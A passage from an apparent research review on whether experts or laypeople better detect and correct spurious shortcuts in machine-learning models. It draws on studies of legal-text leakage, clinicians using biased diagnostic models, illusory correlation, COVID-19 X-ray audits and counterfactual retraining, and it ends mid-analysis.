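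When the researchers merged the two kinds of leakage, the professor and the PhD candidate agreed on 22 of the 30 phrases (73%). DeepSeek agreed with the PhD candidate on 67% and with the professor on 53%. Watson and colleagues call the human agreement moderate and attribute the differences to the subjectivity of the task. They used the list anyway, arguing that their experiments needed to cover many of the strongest cues but did not need every label to be right.

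That is reasonable for their purpose, but 73% agreement is not much to rely on when judging a single phrase. Two people who each labeled a random half of the phrases as leakage would agree on about 50% of them. The sample was only 30 phrases, so the agreement rate over many more could plausibly be from about 56% to 86%.

Some of the disagreement may come from judging phrases without their context. "Claimant failed to" could introduce the tribunal's finding that a claimant failed to prove something, or describe an earlier event, such as failing to attend a meeting. "Unauthorised deduction from", which DeepSeek also marked as leakage, is close to the name of a common type of wage claim. A lawyer would need the rest of the sentence to be sure whether either phrase is leakage.

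The researchers then tested how much the 200 phrases mattered. They scored the models by macro-F1, which averages a measure of accuracy over the three outcomes (win, loss and other), so rare outcomes count as much as common ones.

| Phrases the model could use | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 | 62.3 |
| Only the 200 marked as leakage | 56.1 |
| All in training, but the 200 removed from the test | 60.9 |
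| The 200 removed before training | 61.6 |

Law PhD students who specialised in employment law scored about 51 with the same summaries, so a model could beat them using only the suspect phrases. Watson and colleagues conclude from the last row that the models can still find useful legal signals without the shortcuts. The other 4,800 phrases may instead include leakage that DeepSeek missed, which is hard to rule out because the two lawyers couldn't agree on a quarter of the sample.

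### Marking concepts in bird and animal photographs

In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) tested how people's judgments change a model. They used models that first score an image for a set of concepts and then base their answer only on those scores. One task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the spurious feature was the water or land background. The other was to tell cats from dogs, and the spurious feature was the indoor or outdoor setting.

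Six computer science graduate students marked the concepts they considered spurious. The instructions described the classic case of wolves and snow. The students saw one kind of model's concepts as image patches and the other's as words, such as "harbor" and "hooked seabird beak". Two students judged each trained copy of a model.

The students agreed far more about patches (on average, 97.9% for birds and 82.4% for cats and dogs) than about words (51.4% and 44.8%). The instructions may explain part of the gap. Students had to mark patch concepts that did not focus on the correct object, which they could mostly judge by looking, but they had to mark word concepts that seemed "irrelevant or non-causal", a standard they could more easily interpret differently. Judging a word such as "olive crown" also requires some knowledge of birds.

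The students' choices had very different effects depending on how the researchers used them. The table gives accuracy for the group of images where the model did worst, such as waterbirds on land.

| Concepts and task | Original | Marked concepts removed | Removed, then ordinary retraining | Removed, then CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches, birds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| Patches, cats and dogs | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
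| Words, birds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| Words, cats and dogs | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |

Removing the marked concepts helped the patch models a little and made the word models much worse. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the word models, which used only about 10 to 30 concepts, had too little else to rely on. In one example, ordinary retraining on the same photographs replaced the background concepts the students had removed with new ones, such as water and bamboo.

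CBDebug, the researchers' own method, uses the rulings to change how much each training photograph counts. It shuffles the labels to make a second dataset in which the marked concepts no longer go with either class. A program then estimates the probability η that a photograph's combination of concepts and label comes from the shuffled data, and the photograph receives the weight

u = η / (1 − η)

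A waterbird on land looks like a shuffled example. If its η is 0.8, it gets a weight of 4, while a waterbird on water with an η of 0.2 gets 0.25. CBDebug also mixes images of the marked concepts into some of the low-weight photographs to make those concepts less useful for predicting the label.

The word model for birds improved most, even though students agreed on only about half of its concepts. Close agreement may be unnecessary if people catch enough of the strong background cues. But the results for that model varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16 points, and the effect of the students' choices is hard to separate from random differences in training.

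The researchers also replaced the students with a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo. They told it, in short, that a concept was spurious if it was not a physical attribute of the object. With its answers, the word models scored 58.3% on birds and 87.5% on cats and dogs, close to the students' results. Everyday knowledge and a clear rule seem to be enough to judge harbours and beaches. For skin lesions, where the spurious features include rulers and gel bubbles, the researchers used only the language model. The skin-lesion model's AUROC rose from 0.39 to 0.58, still not far above guessing.

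### What knowledge the judgement needs

Adebayo and colleagues are right, within limits, that judging whether a feature is legitimate ultimately requires domain expertise. Someone who knows only how networks are trained can't judge whether asthma protects a pneumonia patient or whether a tribunal wrote a phrase after reaching its decision. The crowd workers and the computer science students could manage without specialists because their tasks mostly required everyday knowledge. But none of these studies compared domain experts' and machine-learning experts' judgments of the same features, so the claim rests more on reasoning than on measurement.

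Subject expertise is also not enough. A radiologist may know what pneumonia looks like but not where another hospital's technicians put their metal tokens. An employment lawyer has to learn that the case summaries come from finished judgments. These are facts about data collection, and the person who knows them may be neither the specialist nor the engineer.

Some machine-learning expertise helps too. Someone who doesn't know that test data usually share the training data's correlations may take a good test score, or a lopsided pie chart, as proof that a feature is sound. When people object to using a feature such as race because it would be unfair, the disagreement is partly about values, which neither kind of expertise can settle.

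Researchers can make the judgement easier by asking about the fact that decides it. For example, they can ask a lawyer whether someone could have written a phrase before the hearing, instead of whether the phrase is spurious. The lawyer can then look for the answer in the rest of the sentence, without having to choose between several standards for what counts as spurious.

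## How experts and non-experts compare

Very few experiments have given experts and non-experts the same mix of sound and faulty models and reported how well each group told them apart. The 2022 study of planted hospital tags included both groups but did not report their ratings separately, and the tribunal study showed its phrases to two lawyers and no laypeople.

The remaining evidence is weaker. A few experiments compare experts and non-experts directly, but on related tasks such as reading psychological tests or charts about a model. Others test only experts, so any comparison with non-experts relies on separate studies that also differ in other ways. The oldest direct comparisons come from clinical psychology, where researchers wanted to know why trained people kept seeing correlations that did not exist.

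### Clinicians, students and the same mistakes

In the Draw-a-Person test, a patient draws a person and a psychologist reads the drawing for signs of the patient's personality or illness. In the 1960s, the psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman asked clinicians which features of a drawing went with which symptoms. The clinicians largely agreed with one another. *Illusory Correlation* (Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, 2021) reports that 91% linked unusual eyes to suspiciousness and 82% linked a large head to intelligence. Many earlier studies had looked for these links and failed to find them.

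The Chapmans then showed drawings to students who did not know the test. Each drawing came with two statements about the man who had supposedly drawn it, for example that he was suspicious of other people. The statements came from the six symptoms in the clinicians' survey, and the Chapmans assigned them so that no feature of the drawings was correlated with any symptom. When asked what they had noticed, the students reported the same links as the clinicians, including one between unusual eyes and suspiciousness. The Chapmans called this an illusory correlation.

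Loren and Jean Chapman found the same pattern in 1969 with the Rorschach test, in which people say what they see in inkblots. Most of the clinicians they surveyed named certain answers, such as women's clothing, as signs of homosexuality, which American psychiatry then classed as a disorder. Students who read answers paired with personality statements named the same signs, even though the answers and statements were uncorrelated.

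The two groups did different tasks, though. The clinicians reported what they believed from training and practice, and only the students saw the rigged data. The students' answers show that people can arrive at the clinicians' list without meeting a patient, so the clinicians' agreement is no evidence that they learned the list from patients. But the design can't show whether clinicians would have done better than students with the same drawings.

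Dowling and Graham came closer to a direct comparison in 1976. They paired the names of the ten scales of the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire, with statements such as "sleeps whenever possible". No statement appeared more often with one scale than with another. Undergraduates still reported links for six of the ten statements, and graduate students who had taken a course on the questionnaire reported links for nine.

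Watts and colleagues take this as a sign that clinical experience does not necessarily reduce the error. The gap between six and nine is fairly good evidence that the course did not protect the people who took it. It is not strong evidence that training makes people worse, because a course is not the same as years of practice and the number of links that pass a significance test depends partly on the size of each group. The graduate students knew what the scales were supposed to measure, which gave them more ideas about which statements should belong where.

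### Why experience did not correct the error

A psychologist who sees hundreds of patients has plenty of chances to notice that unusual eyes mean nothing. To notice it, however, they need to compare four kinds of case. Suppose 100 patients have drawn a person:

| | Suspicious | Not suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual eyes | 20 (A) | 20 (B) |
| Ordinary eyes | 30 (C) | 30 (D) |

A standard measure of the link is the difference between two proportions:

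ΔP = A / (A + B) − C / (C + D) = 20/40 − 30/60 = 0

Half the patients are suspicious whichever way they draw eyes, so the drawing doesn't help identify suspicious patients. But people tend to give most weight to cell A, the cases where both things are present. Doherty's *Annotated Bibliography* (2003), a guide to research on illusory correlation, describes an experiment by Arkes and Harkness in which people saw the cases one by one and had to remember them. Of the 33 people whose method the researchers could identify, 13 used A alone, 10 used A minus B, 5 checked whether A and D together outnumbered B and C, and only 5 compared the two proportions.

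Experience makes the error worse for someone who judges the correlation by A alone. After 1,000 patients like these, the psychologist has met 200 suspicious people who drew unusual eyes, even though ΔP is still zero.

King and Koehler (2000), in *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference*, list other ways an expectation can persist despite the evidence. Everyday language already links eyes with suspicion, so this is one of the first links people think to check, and they may never check less obvious ones. It is often unclear whether a pair of drawn eyes is unusual, and a psychologist who expects suspicion may interpret them to fit the theory. Cases that fit are also easier to remember.

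Colleagues don't help much if they share the expectation. The test's manuals listed the same signs, so a psychologist who looked them up would have found support. Psychologists call these tests projective because patients are thought to project their personality into them. Chapman and Chapman (1982), in *Test results are what you think they are*, suggest that the tests may also lead clinicians to project their own preconceptions into the results.

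King and Koehler studied graphology, the reading of personality from handwriting. Earlier work on graphology allows a rough comparison of experts with laypeople. Graphologists' interpretations agree with one another at an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.30 for untrained judges. Training increases agreement somewhat but apparently not accuracy, since a review of 17 studies found that graphologists predicted job performance no better than non-graphologists.

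Experts in these fields had little or nothing to find, which makes the fields a harsh test of expertise. Radiology is different, because pneumonia changes an X-ray and radiologists learn to recognize the change. Judging what a model responds to is a closer parallel. Radiologists may have no training in that task and little feedback on it, but they do have strong expectations about what a sensible model would look at.

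### Expectation against data

Expectations can lead people to overestimate correlations. Jennings, Amabile and Ross (1982), in *Informal covariation assessment*, compared judgements based on data with judgements based on theory. In one task, people studied ten pairs of numbers, about which they could have no theory, and estimated how strongly the paired numbers were related. Their estimates were conservative, and they tended to overlook all but strong correlations. When people estimated relationships they had theories about, without seeing any data, their estimates were much higher than the real correlations justified.

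King and Koehler tested what happens when a theory conflicts with clear data. People who knew nothing about graphology looked through 40 handwriting samples, each paired with a personality profile. In the first experiment, the researchers paired samples and profiles at random, and people still reported links that matched graphologists' claims, such as large writing with egotism. In the second, the researchers built in correlations of 0.98. For some participants, large writing went with egotism, as graphologists claim, and for others it went with modesty. Participants' judgements still leaned towards the graphologists' claims after the researchers adjusted for the correlations they had seen.

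A strong pattern can look weaker than it is when it makes no sense to the viewer. For example, viewers may underestimate how well a blurred background predicts a dog's breed, because they don't expect the two to be related and no common phrase links them.

Having no expectation can even be an advantage. In an experiment by Billman and colleagues, which Doherty also summarises, 48 undergraduates picked the more strongly correlated of two small sets of data. They were right 60% of the time overall (guessing would give 50%), but 73% of the time when they had expected no relationship. A layperson may therefore do better than a specialist whose theory is wrong, but should do worse than one whose theory is right.

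Experts' expectations are also easy to change. In *Seek and Ye Shall Find*, Ben-Shakhar, Bar-Hillel and colleagues (1996) gave expert clinicians the results of several psychological tests. They suggested to half of the clinicians that the person had borderline personality disorder, and to the other half that the person had paranoid personality disorder. The clinicians tended to find the suggested disorder. An expert auditor told to look for hospital tags might likewise see reliance on them in sound models as well as faulty ones.

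### Clinicians with a biased model

The best evidence on doctors and faulty models comes from a randomised trial in the medical journal JAMA. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They then judged how likely it was that each of three conditions was the cause: pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease.

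The clinicians assessed two cases without a model's predictions and then six with them. For three of the six, the predictions came from a standard model. For the other three, they came from a model deliberately biased towards pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older, heart failure if the patient was obese, or COPD if the X-ray was blurred. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

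| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by more than the standard models raised it. The loss was about two points smaller with heatmaps, but this difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). The heatmaps may have helped somewhat, but even a 7.2-point improvement would not have made up the whole loss. Only about a third of the clinicians had known that such models can be systematically biased.

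These participants had the expertise to see that being 80 does not mean a patient has pneumonia, but the biased model still misled them, probably largely because of the task. They were diagnosing patients, and nobody asked them to assess the model. Age is relevant to diagnosing pneumonia, so a prediction based on it would often have looked plausible. Each participant also saw only three biased cases and never learned the patients' true diagnoses, which left little chance to spot a pattern.

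The trial therefore measures how much a biased model misleads clinicians, not how often they would recognize one if they were looking. It had no lay group because laypeople can't diagnose respiratory failure. It does show that a qualified person who reads a model's output can't be assumed to correct its shortcuts without looking for them.

### Data scientists and their tools

Machine-learning experts know that models can be biased, but they can misread the tools meant to reveal that bias. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists work with two such tools and surveyed another 197. One was SHAP, and the other builds a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature so that a person can see how the model's prediction depends on, say, age.

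The researchers had planted common faults in the income data. For example, they deleted the ages of some high earners and filled the gaps with the average age, 38. This made being exactly 38 a spurious sign of high income, a fault that careless data cleaning can easily create. It would appear on the age curve as an odd jump at 38.

Kaur and colleagues concluded that data scientists over-trusted and misused both tools, and few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed. Some took a tool's polish and wide use as a reason to believe its output. The results show that machine-learning expertise does not guarantee a correct reading, but the study included no laypeople, so it did not measure how much worse they would do.

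*From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve expert and eleven novice data scientists. Participants explored a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic, using SHAP charts and, if they wanted, their own code. They then answered ten multiple-choice questions about the model and data.

| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.9% | 74.2% |
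| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 5.95 | 6.1 |

The novices' 6.7-point lead could easily be chance. With groups of this size, the standard deviations of 16.4 and 17.3 points give it a standard error of about 7. Naqvi and colleagues attribute the scores more to working style than to ability. Novices studied every chart closely and remembered the details, while experts looked at one chart of each kind and skimmed the rest.

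The interviews are more informative than the scores. Novices mostly treated SHAP as the truth about the model. One recalled a chart as showing that men were more likely to survive, and approved a prediction on that basis. Women on the Titanic survived far more often, and another novice read the charts as showing this. The first novice would have caught the mistake by checking this belief against the raw data or the well-known order to put women and children in the lifeboats.

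Experts were more careful. They began by asking how the data had been collected and for what purpose, tested their own hypotheses with code, and used SHAP as a side check. Some of the charts showed signs that the model had overfit to a few unusual passengers, but several experts blamed SHAP for these signs and trusted it less. Only two of the twelve recognized that the fault lay in the data and the model.

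A heatmap that marks a hospital tag looks odd, and an expert who knows that heatmaps are unreliable can easily use that as a reason to dismiss it without testing the model. This hinders the search for a shortcut as much as believing every chart does.

The novices in this study rated their own machine-learning knowledge at 4.5 out of 7 on average, against 5.4 for the experts. All 23 participants were between 21 and 30, and most had a graduate degree. The study therefore compares levels of skill within one profession rather than experts with laypeople. Its task resembles diagnosis but involved no planted shortcut.

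The study by Naqvi and colleagues also shows how hard it is to tell who is an expert. In a first round of recruitment, 400 people scored well on a test of AI knowledge, but in the interviews most participants knew less than their scores suggested and were using generative AI to get through the study. The researchers discarded that round. They also dropped a self-rating questionnaire because nearly everyone gave themselves high marks. Studies that sort online participants by self-reported experience, as the 2022 hospital-tag study did, may well have put some of them in the wrong group.

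### Predicting what part of a network responds to

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) made another direct comparison in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They tested how well people could work out what makes an internal feature of an image network respond. Participants saw images that strongly activated the feature, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more.

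Some examples were synthetic images generated to activate the feature as strongly as possible, and others were ordinary photographs. People were right 82% of the time with the synthetic images and 92% with the photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. In a second experiment, the photographs helped both experts in such networks and laypeople more than the synthetic images did.

Specialists had developed the synthetic images and used them widely, but expertise in the field did not make these images more useful than plain photographs. This is consistent with the experiment on two imaginary animals, in which the sorted grid of pictures worked well. When an explanation consists of visible things, such as fur or fences, a layperson already has most of the knowledge the task needs.

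However, the task falls well short of a diagnosis. A participant could match photographs perfectly without describing the pattern, and did not have to decide whether the network should respond to it. Expert knowledge should matter more in those later steps.

### The COVID-19 audit

The best argument for expertise comes from audits in which researchers found shortcuts in real models. Early in the pandemic, many teams reported that their models could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built models the same way and investigated what those models had learned.

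DeGrave and colleagues had reason to suspect spurious correlations before they looked at any heatmaps. In the usual training data, all the COVID-19 images came from one source and all the others from another. In their version, 408 positive images came from a public collection of figures from scientific papers and websites, and about 112,000 negative ones came from a single American hospital system. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of a label on the image, would therefore predict the diagnosis perfectly.

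DeGrave and colleagues first tested the models on new data from a hospital region in Spain, where the models lost half of their predictive performance. They then checked whether something other than spurious correlations could explain the drop. Simpler models did no better. The drop also remained when they counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it, which removed patients who had the virus but normal-looking lungs. Models trained on the Spanish data and tested on the first dataset failed too, even though their positive and negative training images came from the same region.

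Next they used heatmaps to identify which features were responsible. The maps sometimes marked the lungs, but they also marked the letters that label the left and right sides of an image, arrows, the edges of the picture and the outline of the heart. Radiologists do not normally look for COVID-19 in those places.

Other studies of planted watermarks and tags have found that heatmaps can mark a sharp-edged object that a model ignores, so heatmaps alone couldn't show whether the model used the letters. DeGrave and colleagues also used a generative network trained to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. It changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but it also added and removed letters and altered the borders of the image. This method covers more than a heatmap does because it can change anything that differs between the two groups.

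Finally, they edited the images. Swapping the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray shifted the models' answers towards the diagnosis that usually went with the letters, more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19. Collarbones tended to appear there in the positive data because of differences in patients' posture.

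This covers nearly every step of a diagnosis, and each tool makes up for a weakness in another. The outside data showed that something was wrong, but not what. The heatmaps and the generative network suggested possible causes, and the edits tested them against a control.

### The skin-image audit

A later paper by DeGrave and others, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI and the expertise of physicians* (2023), examined five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless marks that resemble it. A generative model produced pairs of counterfactual images, and dermatologists described how the images in each pair differed.

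The classifiers relied partly on features that dermatologists use too, such as the pattern of pigment in the mark. They also relied on the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph, which they should have ignored.

A layperson could probably have noticed that one picture was pinker than the other, but it takes a dermatologist to say which changes in the pigment matter for melanoma. The audit included no laypeople, so this difference is an inference from the task.

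### Knowledge, time, tools or freedom to experiment

The two audits succeeded where the doctors in the JAMA trial and many of the data scientists did not. Greater expertise alone does not explain this difference. AI researchers and radiologists also built the COVID-19 models that DeGrave and colleagues copied, and they had the same kinds of training as the auditors and, in many cases, the same public data. Successful audits are also more likely to be published than audits by equally skilled people that missed the fault. The auditors did not report verdicts on a set of sound models, so their false-alarm rate is unknown.

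Time must have mattered, but it can't be the whole explanation. Sessions in the Titanic study lasted 68 minutes on average, about a third of it spent on the SHAP charts, while an audit with several kinds of network takes far longer. But the COVID-19 teams also had time, as did the clinicians who spent whole careers reading drawings.

Better tools explain some of the difference. The clinicians in the JAMA trial had heatmaps at most, while DeGrave and colleagues had heatmaps, a generative network and a second dataset. But their heatmaps were no better than the ones laypeople have. Their audit stood out because they treated the heatmaps as a source of suspicions to test.

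Diagnosing a spurious correlation depends on being free to experiment. The clinicians could not blur an X-ray or change a patient's age and rerun the model, so even those who suspected it could not check. Pfungst was free to experiment with Clever Hans, while the other men had mostly just watched the horse. But the Titanic study shows that this freedom is not enough. Its participants could run any code they liked, and most of the experts still blamed the wrong part of the system or never got as far as identifying one.

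What people do with this freedom depends on what they know. DeGrave and colleagues had the machine-learning expertise to know that using two separate data sources was risky, and the domain expertise to know that doctors don't diagnose COVID-19 from the outline of the heart. Someone without machine-learning expertise might never have ordered the test in Spain. But once someone had pointed out the letters on the X-rays, a non-expert with an editing program and clear instructions could have swapped them just as well.

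An experiment could separate these causes by giving experts and laypeople the same models and equal time, but letting only half of each group edit the images. If laypeople who can edit do as well as experts who can, the experts' advantage comes mostly from access. Nobody seems to have run this experiment on models with shortcuts, so we have to judge how much each of the four causes matters. So far, the case that freedom to experiment and some prior suspicion matter looks stronger than the case that credentials do.

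One part of the COVID-19 audit required more than access, because some of the shortcuts also worked on the outside data from Spain. In both datasets, patients' posture differed between positive and negative images, and the models could recognise a patient's sex. A model that used such cues would have kept some of its accuracy on the Spanish data, and a tester who relied on the score on that data would have counted this accuracy as genuine. DeGrave and colleagues avoided this mistake because they knew that the height of the collarbones in an image is not a sign of COVID-19.

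## How a teacher's skill affects the corrected model

Someone who knows that the height of the collarbones is not a sign of COVID-19 still has to stop the model from using it. If the spurious feature is a hospital tag, they can paint over the tags and retrain the model, but a patient's posture is much harder to remove from an X-ray. Several methods instead collect feedback from a person, called the teacher, and retrain the model on it, so the teacher's mistakes become part of the training data.

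### Correcting the explanation

In explanatory interactive learning, the teacher corrects the model's explanations. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, describe it as a two-step loop. In the debugging session, a program shows the teacher the model's answers to selected images, each with an explanation such as a heatmap. The teacher accepts the explanation or marks what the model should not have used, such as a corner of a scan. In the update step, the program retrains the model with this feedback.

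One way to use the feedback is to add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

prediction error + λ × influence of the marked regions

Here λ sets the weight of the penalty. Another method is to also train on copies of the images with the marked regions filled with noise, so that those regions no longer help to predict the label. Pesenti and colleagues cite earlier studies in which laypeople used such methods to adapt spam filters to their own needs and scientists used them to correct models in their research.

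The teacher can correct only what the explanation shows. For example, marking the optic disc as off limits to stop a model from classifying retinas by the disc's size would also stop it from using the signs of disease inside the disc.

### The follicle model

To test whether a chemical harms the ovaries of rats, toxicologists count the follicles, the small sacs in which egg cells develop. They need separate counts for primordial follicles, which are at the earliest stage, and growing ones. The granulosa cells around the egg form a single layer in a primordial follicle and more than one in a growing follicle. Counting by eye is slow and takes highly trained staff.

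*Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (Bender, Anders and colleagues, 2023) describes a model for this task that came from an industrial partner. It did well on the ordinary test, but heatmaps did not show it using the layers of cells or reveal what it used instead. The researchers then trained a classifier on cut-outs of the follicles and made counterfactual images for it. To turn a primordial follicle into a growing one, the program made it bigger. This shows only that the new classifier relied on size, though the original model could have done the same.

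The temptation is considerable, because follicles get bigger as they develop. These are the numbers of images in a later version of the dataset:

| | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Primordial | 776 | 155 |
| Growing | 117 | 459 |

A model that looked only at size would be right about 1,235 of the 1,507 follicles, or 82%.

### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

Bender and colleagues' method for correcting such models, counterfactual knowledge distillation, works as follows:

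1. A program makes a counterfactual of a training image, for example one that moves the model's answer from "primordial" to "growing". The 2023 version goes on altering the image until the model gives the new answer a probability of 0.8, because images right on the boundary between two answers would change the model very little.
2. The teacher looks at the original and the altered image side by side and decides whether the core feature has changed.
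3. If it has, the altered image is a "true counterfactual" and gets the new label. If it has not, the image is a "false counterfactual" and keeps the original label.
4. The program adds altered images to the training data with these labels and retrains the model. It can then repeat the whole process.

Suppose the program enlarges a small primordial follicle without adding any cells. The model now classifies it as "growing", but the teacher still sees one layer of cells and calls the counterfactual false. The image goes into the training data as a large primordial follicle. Such follicles are rare, so the image weakens the link between size and class.

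Versions of the method differ in which images they add. The 2023 version adds both true and false counterfactuals. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes the same procedure in its text, but its printed algorithm adds only the false ones. Delzer and Bender also added only false counterfactuals when they tested the method again in 2026. True counterfactuals mostly look like images that are already common, such as large growing follicles, so adding them would worsen the imbalance.

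The teacher doesn't have to name the spurious feature or even know that there is one. In 2025, Bender and colleagues wrote that the process "requires only domain knowledge (but no data science expertise)". This is plausible for the teacher's part of the work, since pathologists judge every day whether a follicle has one layer of cells or two. Training the image generator and running the procedure still require machine-learning expertise, but someone other than the teacher can do both.

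The teacher does need domain knowledge, though. In one experiment, Bender and colleagues (2023) corrected a model that distinguished muscle from cancer-related tissue partly by how strongly the sample was stained. The model became more accurate on data where staining and tissue type weren't correlated. But after looking at the new counterfactual images, they left open whether the model's new strategy made medical sense. People who can't judge that about the finished model could hardly have answered the questions a teacher must answer about hundreds of altered images.

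None of these papers tests the claim by comparing teachers who have machine-learning or domain expertise with teachers who don't.

### Four teachers and a bright square

The 2025 paper does compare different sorts of teacher. The images showed a small square on a plain background. The model had to say whether the square was dark or bright, and the spurious feature was the brightness of the background. The correlation between the two was 0.6, which in a balanced dataset means that they matched in 80 of every 100 images. The researchers ran one round of correction with each of four teachers:

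- A human teacher looked at each pair of images and chose whether to add the altered one to the training data.
- The oracle was a second model, trained on data without the spurious correlation. It added a counterfactual whenever its own answer differed from the answer of the model under correction.
- The mask teacher was a program that knew where the core feature was. It checked whether more of the change fell inside that region or outside it.
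- The random teacher added or discarded each counterfactual with equal probability.

The oracle improved the model most, and the human and mask teachers also helped. The random teacher lowered the model's performance to chance. Bender and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the teacher's knowledge, not just from having more images.

The paper does not report who the human teachers were or how many took part. The task needs no special knowledge, since anyone can see whether a square is bright. The experiment shows that a person can do the teacher's job when the right answer is obvious, but it provides little evidence about tasks where the teacher needs expertise.

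In a comparison in the 2023 paper, the model had to recognise blond hair, and the spurious feature was the brightness of the whole photograph. Human and oracle teachers again gave similar results, as did people who used a SpRAy-like map of the changes to reject whole clusters of counterfactuals at once. Judging whole clusters saves a lot of time, but one bad decision mislabels every image in the cluster.

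The follicle task did require specialist knowledge, and the researchers acted as the teachers, with 100 counterfactuals in each of three rounds. Afterwards, the program turned growing follicles into primordial ones by removing granulosa cells instead of shrinking the follicle. This is encouraging, but the team did not measure the improvement because they had no unbiased follicle images to test on.

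### Results with an oracle

Most published numbers come from oracles, and Delzer and Bender's results are typical. They divided each dataset into four groups, such as small primordial and large growing follicles, and measured accuracy in each. The first four datasets below are the symmetric versions from their SpRAy test, in which the spurious feature matched the label in 98% of the training images. The fifth is an asymmetric version.

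| What the model predicts | Average of the four groups, before and after | Worst group, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of square | 51.1% → 94.5% | 1.8% → 88.3% |
| Smiling | 51.3% → 79.6% | 7.3% → 51.2% |
| Blond hair | 72.7% → 79.1% | 38.2% → 52.1% |
| Cancer in tissue | 55.3% → 78.7% | 9.2% → 45.9% |
| Cancer in tissue, asymmetric version | 75.4% → 75.4% | 42.1% → 36.2% |
| Maturity of follicles | 72.5% → 83.9% | 48.1% → 66.7% |

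The 2025 paper gives the same corrected average for follicles but a starting point of 65.9%, so the size of that gain is uncertain.

Most of these improvements are large, but they show what a very good teacher could achieve, not what a typical person would. An oracle needs training data without the spurious correlation, and the 2023 paper points out that anyone who had such data should simply train the model on it. Delzer and Bender assume that a practitioner could replace the oracle and classify images accurately, even those from rare groups. The researchers made four counterfactuals for every image, so for a dataset of 1,000 images the practitioner would have to make 4,000 judgements, which would take about 11 hours at ten seconds each.

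Even an oracle did not help with the asymmetric tissue data. A teacher can correct a fault only if the altered images show it, which depends on the program that makes them. The 2025 team kept the oracle but replaced this program with each of three older ones. With two of them, the square model stayed at 51.1%. The third raised it to 88.1% but made the tissue model slightly worse.

### Scattered mistakes

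The 2023 paper says the method is, in principle, as robust to a teacher's labelling mistakes as ordinary supervised learning, which also depends on human labels. A worked example shows when this is reassuring.

Suppose a model relies so heavily on a shortcut that, of 1,000 counterfactuals, 800 change only the spurious feature and 200 change the core feature. The program adds to the training data only the images that the teacher calls false, with their original labels. A teacher who is right 90% of the time on both kinds of image correctly calls 720 of the 800 false. They also wrongly call 20 of the 200 false, and the program adds those 20 with the wrong label.

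| Teacher is right | Correct labels added | Wrong labels added | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 800 | 0 | 0% |
| 90% | 720 | 20 | 2.7% |
| 70% | 560 | 60 | 9.7% |
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 20% |

The procedure works even when the teacher makes many mistakes. The teacher with 90% accuracy makes 100 mistakes, but 80 of them are wrong acceptances, which only deprive the model of some useful images. Even a teacher who decides by coin toss adds four correct labels for every wrong one.

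The random teacher may have ruined the square model because the mix of counterfactuals was different. With a correlation of only 0.6, the model may have used the square itself quite often, and then more of the counterfactuals would have changed the core feature. If the numbers in the example are reversed, so that 200 counterfactuals change only the spurious feature and 800 change the core feature, the random teacher adds 100 correct labels and 400 wrong ones. Alternatively, the experiment may have added true counterfactuals as well, as the paper's text describes, in which case half of a random teacher's labels would be wrong regardless of the mix. The paper does not report the counts needed to decide between these explanations.

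A successful correction produces the reversed mix, so it matters for good teachers too. As the model comes to rely on the core feature, more of its counterfactuals change that feature and fewer are false. The 90% teacher now adds 180 correct labels and 80 wrong ones, so 31% of the new labels are wrong, although the teacher is as skilled as before. A moderately skilled teacher may therefore help more in the first round than in the fifth.

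### A teacher who believes in the shortcut

In the example, the teacher's mistakes were random. Suppose instead that the teacher thinks a growing follicle is just a big one. This belief is reasonable because it fits the name and 82% of the images.

Suppose that 800 of the same 1,000 counterfactuals change only the size of the follicle and 200 change only the layers of cells. When the program enlarges a primordial follicle, this teacher agrees that it is now a growing one and accepts the counterfactual. When the program adds a layer of cells to a small follicle, the teacher rejects the change because the follicle is still small, and the image goes into the training data wrongly labeled "primordial".

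| | Teacher who counts layers | Teacher who goes by size |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals accepted | 200 | 800 |
| Counterfactuals rejected and added | 800, all with correct labels | 200, all with wrong labels |
| Share accepted | 20% | 80% |

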